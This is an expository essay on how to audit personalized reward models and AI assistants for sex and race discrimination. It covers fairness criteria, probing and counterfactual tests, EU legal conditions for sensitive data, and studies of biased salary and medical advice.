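These studies used recorded groups and predicted medical outcomes. Applying the test to a reward model requires deciding what counts as an error. In the invented population, women choose the high salary figure 38% of the time and men 62%. A model that has no information about a user can only guess, and is right half the time. A model given only the user's sex would predict the lower figure for every woman and the high figure for every man, and would be right 62% of the time for each group. Accuracy improves for both groups, and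 neither would get more accurate predictions by being treated as the other, so the model passes.

But ambitious women like Robin choose the high figure 80% of the time. For them, accuracy falls from 50% to 20%. The test compares averages for whole groups, so it can't detect this loss unless the auditor examines ambitious women separately.

Women also don't benefit if we measure the advice itself. A generic model that breaks ties at random gives half the women the high figure, while the model that uses sex gives it to none of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that people prefer more accurate predictions, but acknowledge that this isn't always true. Salary advice is one exception. The condition is therefore a useful minimum if the auditor measures something users want.

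When the system infers the group, errors reduce the benefit further. If it identifies sex correctly 75% of the time, the 62% accuracy in the example falls to 0.75 × 62% + 0.25 × 38%, or 56%. The gain disappears if it identifies sex correctly only 50% of the time.

### What would make the treatment wrong

Philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong, and their accounts apply differently to a reward model. Hellman argues that unequal treatment is wrong when it demeans people, that is, when it expresses that they have lower worth. An instruction to recommend less "because she is a woman" would do that even if Robin never saw it. It is harder to say what a slightly lower figure expresses when only a statistical audit could reveal the pattern.

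The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson emphasizes treating people as individuals. Roughly, a decision-maker should give weight to what someone has chosen, where that evidence is reasonably available, and shouldn't assume that their group determines their choices. This principle counts against a system that applies the average for women to Robin when it could consult Robin's own choices or ask. It also explains why a man has a legitimate complaint if the model mistakes him for a woman. It can't rule out all generalizing, however, because every prediction generalizes.

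Hellman has argued elsewhere for a duty not to compound injustice. If women learned to ask for less because employers penalized them for asking for more, an assistant that treats their caution as a reason to recommend less adds a second loss to the first. This applies even when the model predicts Robin's own taste perfectly, which makes it the most demanding of the three objections for personalized reward models. It doesn't explain what is wrong with giving a misclassified man a lower figure, since he didn't suffer the original injustice.

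### The case for difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that ignoring group membership is often a mistake. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. A model can do well on such tests and still get facts wrong. For example, Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

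The researchers wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Some questions are factual, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews. Others depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts.

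They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated alike)

If a model draws 600 correct distinctions in the first half and 200 unwarranted ones in the second, it scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness.

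Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, rarely exceeded 0.75 on difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. With that instruction, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then deny any difference. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to draw them even where they shouldn't.

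These models date from 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four benchmarks that depend on values. They suspected that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They therefore had each model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, then answer the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with methods that included showing the model worked examples.

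The method didn't fully remove the problem. Some models defaulted to equal treatment in the first step instead, and correcting that step didn't always improve the final answer. Still, a career assistant could use the same order, deciding whether sex matters to a salary question before consulting anything it had inferred about Robin.

The benchmarks don't resolve much of the moral disagreement. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark some of the "correct" answers wrong, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values. The benchmark questions also concern groups in general and omit medical reasons for treating people differently. A model could score perfectly and still rely on a bad guess about the person it is advising.

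### OpenAI's published rules

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included a rule called "Uphold fairness". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this rule separately from the user-level rules and guidelines. Under the October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Guidelines are the rules that are easiest to override. If the fairness rule kept its rank, personalization couldn't override it. A year later, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and human agency.

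OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can identify and question unfairness. Robin can't do that without knowing that Alex received a different figure.

The October 2025 edition also encouraged, but didn't require, outside developers who build on OpenAI's models to follow its principles on customization. A company that built Robin's career assistant on one of those models would have had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, but could have set its own rules for personalization.

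## Auditing the reward model: whether it encodes the attribute and uses it

An outsider can only compare the answers that Alex and Robin receive. An auditor with access to the reward model can also read the user representations and score any answer for any user. The auditor can therefore test separately for capacity (whether the representation reveals the user's group) and use (whether the scores depend on the group), and a model can pass either test and fail the other.

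### Choosing attributes, tasks and harms

The auditor should write down the scope before looking at results. Applicable laws suggest which attributes to include. For an employer's tool in the US, these would be at least race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability. If the auditor tests 20 attributes at the usual 5% significance level, an average of one will raise a false alarm even if the model uses none of them. Choosing the attributes after seeing the results would invite the "proxy fishing" that Tschantz warns about.

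The tasks should be ones where the right answer doesn't depend on the attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows how to write them. Its salary prompts state every factor that should legitimately affect pay, its medical prompts cover only cases where the advice is the same for everyone, and its legal prompts give the user's location so it's clear which law applies.

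The harm has to be something the auditor can measure in the scores. In the salary example, the harm is a lower recommendation, so the auditor measures the score of the higher figure minus the score of the lower one. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

### Obtaining group labels

For both tests, the auditor needs to know which users belong to which group, at least when working with real users. Asking users is the most accurate method, but many won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest.

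The alternative is to estimate the group, for example with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the method Meta uses for race. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested it on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. They labeled people Black or white when the estimated probability passed 50%, Meta's cut-off. Of the people labeled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labeled white, 14% were Black. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labeled Black to 38%, but excluded people whose names are weak evidence of race.

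Such errors make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 0.10 points lower for Black users than for everyone else. With the 50% cut-off, about half of the users labeled Black and 14% of those labeled white are actually Black, so the auditor would measure a difference of about 0.035 points, roughly a third of the true one.

Imana and colleagues prove a similar result for adverts and propose a correction that uses known error rates to estimate how many people of each race saw an advert. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed cases in which the platform delivered an advert to Black users at 74% to 92% of the fair rate, while the corrected test detected them. But the correction treats the error rates as exact, so it can make a result look more certain than it is. In the reward example, an auditor could divide the measured difference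 by 0.35 to estimate the true difference. The standard error would also be divided by 0.35, so this wouldn't make it any clearer whether a difference exists.

The proof also assumes that the system responds to people's true group. A reward model that has learned to use surnames may respond to the same clues the auditor uses to estimate group. The auditor's labels would then match the model's guesses better than they match users' true groups, and the measured difference between groups could be larger than the true difference.

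### Legal conditions for holding the labels in the EU

Collecting users' race or political views to test for discrimination conflicts with the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy association IAPP.

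The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of simple necessity, but lawmakers restored the stricter wording, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. A company must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
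- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

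The first condition is a reason to start with invented users wherever testing with them would be enough to answer the question. The fourth is awkward for outside auditors, who may have to send their test code to the company and receive only the totals. For systems that aren't high-risk, which probably include Robin's career assistant, Article 4a allows such testing but doesn't require it. Sex and age are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so an auditor who studies only those doesn't need the exception, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

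### Probing the user representation

To test whether the user representation encodes the attribute, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the attribute from it, then tests the classifier on new users. No user's data must appear in both the training and test sets, or the classifier can score well by recognizing that person. If the representation is a written persona, the auditor can ask a language model to guess the attribute from it.

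A classifier's accuracy has to be compared with the base rate. If 13% of users are Black, a classifier that always predicts "not Black" is right 87% of the time. The share of each group that the classifier identifies correctly is a better measure. With 1,000 unseen users, half of them women, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. In the invented population described earlier, a classifier given only two of each user's choices between warm and blunt answers would identify sex correctly for 80% of users.

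Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, provide a precedent. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) reviews studies in which user embeddings leaked private attributes. It also cites earlier research that inferred users' gender from their ratings after only a small number of users had disclosed it. An auditor may therefore need labels for only some users.

If the classifier fails, the reward model may still encode the attribute in a form the classifier can't detect. A linear probe, for example, misses patterns that depend on how two numbers interact, so the auditor should also try more flexible classifiers.

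### Sharma's test for small pockets

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide a small set of users whose group is obvious. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them.

The test takes one input at a time and divides its values into regions, such as ten equal slices of users. It flags the input if the group's share of users in any region reaches a threshold T:

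T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all users. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, measured as a Bayes factor: how many times likelier a member of the group is to fall in that region than a non-member. The threshold is the share a region reaches when its evidence is exactly B:

| Group's share of all users | B = 3 | B = 10 | B = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 24% | 37% |
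| 13% | 31% | 60% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 95% |

A 95% threshold for every group would be much harder to reach for small groups. It requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the users, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

No regulator has set a value for B. Sharma uses 19 and 3 as illustrations and suggests comparing an input with those reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores in lending. The auditor must also choose the size of the regions, since smaller ones reveal smaller pockets but produce more false alarms. If half of all users are women and a region holds five people, all five will be women about 3% of the time by chance. A vector with 300 entries and ten such regions for each entry would produce about 94 false flags. Sharma therefore recommends a confidence interval, and the experiments compare its lower end with the threshold.

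Mutual information and correlation miss small pockets because they average over everyone. Sharma created three artificial inputs for a group that made up 20% of the records, each with a region where the group's true share was about 83%. The table shows the test's estimate of that share, with mutual information converted to bits:

| Where the group is concentrated | Estimated highest share | Mutual information | Correlation |
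|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises gradually across the range | 81% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| One-tenth of the records, mid-range | 78% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| A rare value held by 1% of the records | 74% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Mutual information weights each value by how common it is, so a rare value contributes almost nothing, even when anyone who has it probably belongs to the group. Correlation measures a steady rise or fall, so it misses a group concentrated in the middle of the range.

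The same thing happens in a well-known set of US census records. Being born in the United States has over four times as much mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander as being born in China does, even though only 1% of the people born in the United States belonged to that group, compared with 98% of those born in China. The mutual information is higher for the United States because almost 44,000 people in the records were born there, and only 122 were born in China.

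Testing inputs one at a time also misses combinations, as Sharma acknowledges. In the invented population, women are four times as likely as men to make a given warm choice, so 80% of the people who make it are women, which is below the 91% threshold for B = 10. An auditor who tested two such choices separately would therefore clear both, but 94% of the people who make both are women, which is above the threshold.

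This matters for a user vector, which may spread information about sex over hundreds of entries. One remedy is to combine the two methods by ranking unseen users by the classifier's prediction and applying the threshold to the highest-ranked users. Sharma suggests a similar method for language models, using a classifier that estimates group membership from the whole input text.

Estimated labels require a lower threshold, because errors make a region's share of group members appear closer to the average. In Sharma's example, the estimate averages 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, so a region where 95% of people belong to the group appears to have only 86%. The suggested adjustment to the threshold fails if the input being tested was also used to make the estimate. For instance, an auditor who inferred race from surnames couldn't rely on it to test a persona that included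 the surname.

### Sharma's feature adjuster

Sharma's feature adjuster modifies an input that reveals too much about the protected attribute, instead of deleting it as developers usually do. A small model calculates a correction from the person's other inputs, and the program adds it to the flagged input. Training balances lowering the highest group share in any region against keeping the corrections small. The adjuster needs group labels only during training.

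Sharma tested the adjuster on Californian census data, predicting whether someone earned over $50,000. Of the people with the lowest level of schooling, 29% belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% overall, so the schooling input partly revealed race. At a medium setting, the adjuster reduced the 29% share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deleting the input would have lost. Adding random noise worked much worse. By the time it had reduced the share to 20%, the input no longer improved accuracy.

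No experiment in the paper involves a reward model. The adjuster also treats each input separately, so a group could still be recoverable from the inputs combined. Sharma adds that it is unsettled whether using group labels this way is legal.

### Swapping the user and keeping the answers

To test whether the reward model uses the attribute, the auditor changes the user representation, keeps the question and both answers fixed, and scores the answers again. Weerts and colleagues note that in a simple linear model, an input's coefficient shows its influence, but that complex models require an intervention of this kind.

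The auditor records the reward gap for each answer and whether the preferred answer changes. Alex and Robin might produce these scores:

| | With Alex's vector | With Robin's vector | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High figure | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Lower figure | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Lead of the high figure | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Part of the 0.9 gap for the high figure may be a constant that the model adds to all of one user's scores. Demir and colleagues point out that scores under different prompts share no common scale, and the same is true of scores for different users. Any such constant cancels out of the lead, as it did in their prompt-swap test. The lead is half a point larger with Alex's vector, and this difference is the number to report.

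*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used matched images to test reward models for AI-generated pictures, and found that the race and gender of the people shown predicted the scores. Those tests changed the content being scored, whereas an audit of a personalized reward model changes only the user.

### Three ways to change the user

The simplest intervention is to swap the vectors of two real users who belong to different groups but match in other ways. Both vectors are realistic, but the swap replaces all the model's information about the person, including legitimate tastes. If Robin has asked for cautious advice and Alex hasn't, a difference in their leads may have nothing to do with sex.

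The auditor should therefore match users on whatever justifies a different answer, such as earlier choices about salary advice. In the invented population, when two users have each chosen the high figure once, the model's prediction is 74% for the one who prefers blunt answers and 59% for the one who prefers warm ones. Matching on tone as well would remove this difference, but the model had learned to tell women from men by tone, so the auditor would be hiding the effect the audit was meant to find.

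Weerts and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a hiring model that barely uses an applicant's degree subject but relies heavily on years of programming experience. Someone who had studied computer science would probably have more programming experience, so the effect of changing the subject depends on whether the experience changes too. An auditor who swaps an attribute should say which other features change with it.

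A second intervention changes only part of the vector, by subtracting each user's component along the direction that a linear probe for sex defines. Suppose Robin's component is +1 and Alex's is −1, and each unit lowers the high figure's lead by 0.25. Removing the direction raises Robin's lead from −0.2 to +0.05 and lowers Alex's from +0.3 to +0.05. The leads are now equal, so the whole half-point difference came from that direction. If the lead had not depended on it, removing it would have changed nothing, however accurately the probe predicted sex.

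Removing the direction that encodes sex is more precise than a swap, but it may also remove a preference for warm answers if the direction encodes that too. Information about sex can remain elsewhere in the vector. The altered vector may also not resemble any real user's, so the model's scores for it may be unreliable. The auditor can remove a random direction of the same size to check whether the leads change as much.

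If the model uses a written persona, the auditor can edit the text, for example by replacing "a woman in her fifties" with "a man in his fifties". This requires no group labels, and anyone can see exactly what changed. Of the three methods, it is the best for showing that a model responds to an explicit label. But it is the worst for showing that the model doesn't respond to the group, because it tests only what the persona states openly. A phrase such as "values modest, reassuring advice", which may hint at gender, would stay in both versions.

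### A worked example

An auditor forms 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a man and a woman matched on occupation, experience and past choices about salary advice. For each pair, the auditor scores the same two salary drafts with both vectors and subtracts the high figure's lead for the woman from its lead for the man. The average gap is 0.05 points in the men's favor, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is

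0.6 / √1,000 = 0.019

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. A gap this large would be unlikely if the model treated the two groups alike on average. It is also close to the smallest that such an audit can reliably find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of 0.05, the auditor needs about 1,130 pairs.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had used only 100 pairs of people with ten versions of the question each, the standard error could be as high as 0.06, and the result would be inconclusive.

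The average effect is small. A lead of 0.05 raises the predicted preference for the high figure from 50% to 51%. But the standard deviation is 12 times the average, so many pairs have a much larger gap, in one direction or the other. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 41% of them exceed half a point, and a gap of that size was enough to give Alex and Robin different advice.

The number of recommendations that change depends on the size of the initial leads. Suppose each pair's average lead also follows a normal distribution, centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The preferred figure then differs between the man and the woman in about 186 of the 1,000 pairs, with the man getting the high figure in about 102 and the woman in about 84. Reporting only the net difference of 18 would hide most of the changes.

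Blaming all 186 changes on sex would be just as misleading, because any two people have different tastes. The auditor needs a comparison group of pairs of users of the same sex, matched in the same way. If their gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.55, the preferred figure would change in about 171 of 1,000 pairs. Ordinary differences between users would then explain nearly all the changes, and the average gap of 0.05 would be the main evidence that the model uses sex.

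Even that gap might come from tastes that the matching missed. The auditor can partly check this by removing the sex direction from the vectors and, as a control, removing random directions instead. If the average gap disappears only when the auditor removes the sex direction, information linked to sex is the likelier explanation. If the gap remains in both cases, or if no classifier could predict sex from the vectors, the auditor should look for a difference between the men and women that the matching missed.

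### Errors from the measuring method

Some personalized reward models are judges, which read both answers in one prompt and pick the better one, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this in 12 models, most built to return a choice with probabilities instead of text. On a test of social stereotypes, reversing the order of two options changed between 0% and 73% of a model's choices. An effect near the top of that range would hide a gap of 0.05, so the auditor should run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Repeating some runs unchanged shows how much the scores vary on their own.

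Mozo Quesada and colleagues also recommend recording probabilities along with choices. One commercial model looked almost free of bias because it answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but among the other options it still tended to assign more probability to the stereotyped one. Similarly, a reward model can prefer the same salary figure for a man and a woman, but by a much smaller margin for one of them. Best-of-two selection would pick the same figure for both, but a policy trained on the scores could still learn from the difference.

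## Auditing the answers: whether differences reach users and are warranted

A gap in reward scores matters to Robin only if it changes an answer. The policy may give everyone the same advice regardless of the scores, or it may treat users differently for reasons unrelated to the reward model. An auditor therefore has to test the answers, which an outsider can do with a few accounts.

### Questions and pairs

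The auditor needs some questions for which the user's group shouldn't matter, such as salary questions that include everything relevant to pay, and some for which it should. An assistant that ignored sex and religion would pass a test made only of salary questions. In one legal question from Wang and colleagues, a shop bans staff from covering their heads, and the task is to identify which headpiece it may refuse to let an applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

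Some popular test questions have no right answer. For instance, a model might have to complete the sentence "The woman worked as...". Whether "a nurse" is a bad completion depends on whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be, which the question doesn't specify. According to Wang and colleagues, more than half of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed have this problem.

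A model may also answer a factual question wrongly just because it doesn't know the fact. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, a test of ten models, leaves out factual questions for this reason. An auditor can keep these questions and ask the model for the fact separately to see whether it knows it.

For each question, the auditor writes two versions that differ only in a cue to the group, and sends each version several times in new chats, because one answer to each is nearly useless. In the salary example with η = 1, the policy recommends the high figure to Alex 57% of the time and to Robin 45%. If the auditor asks once as each user, the two answers differ 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the policy recommended the high figure to each user half the time. The auditor needs about 250 answers for each user to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At η = 10, where the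 policy recommends the high figure to Alex 95% of the time and to Robin 12%, eight answers for each user would usually be enough.

### Substance and wording

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) shows why an auditor should compare more than the salary figure. The researchers sent four models 80,000 requests for negotiation advice, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. Even the smallest gap is about four times the roughly $400 that Kearney and colleagues found with real conversations.

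The models also ranked 25 terms of employment by how important they were to negotiate. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance ranked higher for men. These differences closely followed the opinions of 500 American adults about which terms suit a family's main earner and which suit its main caregiver. In a separate experiment with free-form answers, none of the prompts mentioned children, but answers for women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support. Answers for men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

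Each of these suggestions is reasonable on its own, so a user would have no reason to object. The pattern appears only when someone compares many answers.

To compare wording, Islam measures how often types of word appear in texts for each group and uses a classifier to score how formal the texts are. If "driven" made up 25 of 500 adjectives in answers to men and 10 of 600 in answers to women, its odds of appearing would be about three times as high for men. Such counts are easy to produce, but an auditor can't tell from them whether anyone received worse advice. To find that out, the auditor needs people to compare the answers without knowing who received which.

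### Four ways to signal a group

The auditor also has to decide how the assistant will learn that a user is a woman. Tonneau and colleagues, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much this choice matters. They put 14.8 million prompts about health care, pay and legal problems to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, and used four kinds of cue to race or gender:

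- a first name stored in memory, such as Tyrone
- an explicit statement in memory, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- for race only, the question itself rewritten in African American English

For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern. These are the averages for race:

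| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, name and explicit statement | 0.84 |
| Same group, all pairs of different cues | 0.66 |
| Same group, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |

The pattern of answers therefore depended more on how a user's race came up than on which race it was. But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't establish equal treatment, because correlation ignores constant differences. If a model took $1,000 off every Black user's salary, the correlation would still be 1.

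Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared average answers too. For salaries, the ratio between groups depended on the cue:

| Model | Black average ÷ white average | Women's average ÷ men's average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.999 to 1.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.976 to 1.007 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.976 to 1.004 |

Every range includes ratios above and below 1, so changing the cue can reverse the finding. In eight of the nine combinations of subject and model, the race gap changed direction between cues, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of the gender gap.

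An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right. Dialect and earlier conversations differed from it most often for race, and they are closer to how people reveal their race in practice than a label in memory is.

One of the study's two explanations is that models recognize some cues much better than others. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit statements, 9% to 36% from names, 10% from dialect and about 0.2% from earlier conversations.

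Cues also change the prompt in other ways. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompts by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it slightly. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of either other model, so it was evidently responding to the form of the language rather than to a guess about race.

Random variation explains little of the difference between cues. The researchers reran GPT-5.2 five times on 150 salary prompts for each cue, and the standard deviation of a cue's average recommendation across runs was at most $676. The averages for different cues ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000. However, a gap of a few hundred dollars in a single run of that size would be weak evidence of a real difference.

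### What a test with one cue can show

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues on seven models and found much higher correlations, from 0.91 to 0.96. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Weeber's team correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated only the changes that the cues caused.

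Conclusions about groups still depended on the cue. Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real conversation history, and in 20 when users stated their group outright. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of the nine combinations found with conversation histories.

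Testing one cue can be enough to show that an assistant treats users differently. If it stores users' names and gives lower figures to women's names, real women receive lower figures. But finding no difference with names doesn't rule out worse treatment of women, since the assistant may respond to how they write or what they discuss. A difference that appears only with explicit statements may not affect users who never make them. Auditors should therefore report the result for each cue separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

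### Comparing reliance with the evidence

Once the auditor has found a difference, someone has to judge whether the task warrants it. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) makes part of that judgment measurable by comparing how much a model relies on an input with how much reliance the evidence supports.

In their main experiment, a model reads about two simulated patients and chooses which one should have priority. Some fields in the descriptions affect a patient's risk. Others are proxies, whose values vary with a hidden group that the prompt never mentions. The researchers replace one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have in the other group, and keep everything else the same:

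reliance = P(model picks the patient, with group 1's proxies) − P(model picks the patient, with group 0's proxies)

excess = the model's reliance − the reference's reliance

One reference is the rule that generated the risks. The other is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 labeled examples given to the model. The excess is positive when the model uses the proxies more than the evidence supports and negative when it uses them less.

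Wu and Xiao first made the proxies worthless as predictors. The regression's average reliance was zero, but all four language models used them anyway. Part of the reason was how the proxies looked. When the researchers labeled the same categories "level 1" to "level 4", the models generally relied on them more than when the labels were arbitrary pairs of letters:

| Model | Reliance on worthless numeric proxies | Extra reliance with ordered labels |
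|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 points | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 points | 5.6 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 points | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 points | 5.3 points |

The researchers then made the proxies more and more useful. The regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, but the models' hardly changed. DeepSeek's was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 when it should have been 23. An audit that measured only whether swapping the proxies changed the choice would have given nearly the same result both times, even though DeepSeek's reliance was about right only in the second case and far too high in the first.

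Accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. In one condition, the models' accuracy differed by about two points while their reliance on the proxies differed by 16.7. A developer who checks only how often the model ranks patients correctly could therefore miss a large excess in its reliance on the proxies.

The results were less alarming on real hospital records, on which Wu and Xiao tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they changed patients' insurer and source of admission, two categories with no natural order, to values typical of the other racial group, the model's choices shifted by only 0.2 points. But when they made Medicaid coverage a real predictor and changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, the choices shifted by 40 points, while the evidence supported a shift of 10.

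### Where such a reference exists

The method requires a recorded outcome to predict, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans or patients returned to hospital. An audit of salary advice could use the offers employers made to people with given qualifications. If those offers were $4,000 higher in one city than in another for the same job, and the assistant's recommendations for the two cities differed by $9,000, the excess would be $5,000.

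The same calculation, applied to sex, could justify the unwarranted differences the audit is meant to find. If employers pay women 5% less for the same work, a regression that includes sex will support recommending 5% less pay to women. The auditor must therefore decide which inputs may count before measuring how much they should count. Wu and Xiao deliberately leave the choice of inputs to the rules of each setting.

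Developers could make a similar argument about preferences, since women may on average value flexible hours more than men do. The general objection to applying a group's average to an individual still holds, and such averages can also change. Born and colleagues cite research in which the gap between women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people saw the long-term cost in pay.

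Many questions have no outcome to predict. No dataset records whether a tenant should have received different legal advice because of her religion, so a lawyer has to decide. Doctors have to make the same judgment about questions on symptoms. These experts should label the questions before seeing the model's answers. The labels also need updating. For example, the legal questions by Wang and colleagues reflect US law at the end of 2024. When a question depends on values, the auditor should state which value the test assumes. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging scores from tests that assume different values.

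A difference can also be unwarranted when it doesn't depend on the user's group. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended the same salary questions to different real conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. But recommendations after individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. Llama recommended more to people who had discussed luxury travel and less to those who had discussed a job search or a tight budget. Travel plans don't affect what an employer will pay, so an audit limited to group averages would miss most of the unjustified variation.

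### Fresh accounts and long histories

An auditor who opens a new account tests an assistant that has no information about its user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people enter the same 13 prompts into ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts, and compared the results with answers from the same models without any user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in people's own accounts.

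Some of that difference may not come from personalization, because a chatbot's website may use different instructions from the developer interface. The published comparison also measures how varied the answers were, not whether they differed by race or gender. Still, it shows that a test without user histories can misrepresent what people see.

Simulated users are a cheaper alternative. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried three kinds, and only those with a written profile received answers as varied as real accounts did. Adding other people's past chats produced less variety.

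Memory can also change an assistant gradually, which a single test can't detect. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 exchanges with each of six models and tested them every 20 exchanges. During a test, the model could read its memory but not add to it, so the test couldn't affect later results. An auditor of a career assistant should also test at intervals and prevent the tests from adding to its memory.

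In the main experiments, up to 30% of the simulated user's messages contained prejudiced remarks. The researchers measured the spread between a model's average scores for different groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. With one memory system and prejudiced remarks in 30% of messages, the spread grew after 80 exchanges by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3, but barely changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These scores concerned other people, such as job candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary history makes an assistant treat its own user worse.

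The auditor should use the product's own memory rules because they affect the result. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model updated a user profile over eight rounds, with instructions to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them. The paper acknowledges that this instruction favors a growing profile.

Studies with real users also need a comparison group without personalization. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask language models for advice daily for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use. Without the comparison group, the researchers could have attributed these changes to personalization.

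### Turning personalization off

The simplest way to measure the effect of personalization is to ask the same questions again with it switched off. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) made this kind of comparison for emotional reasoning and found that adding a user profile to memory significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models.

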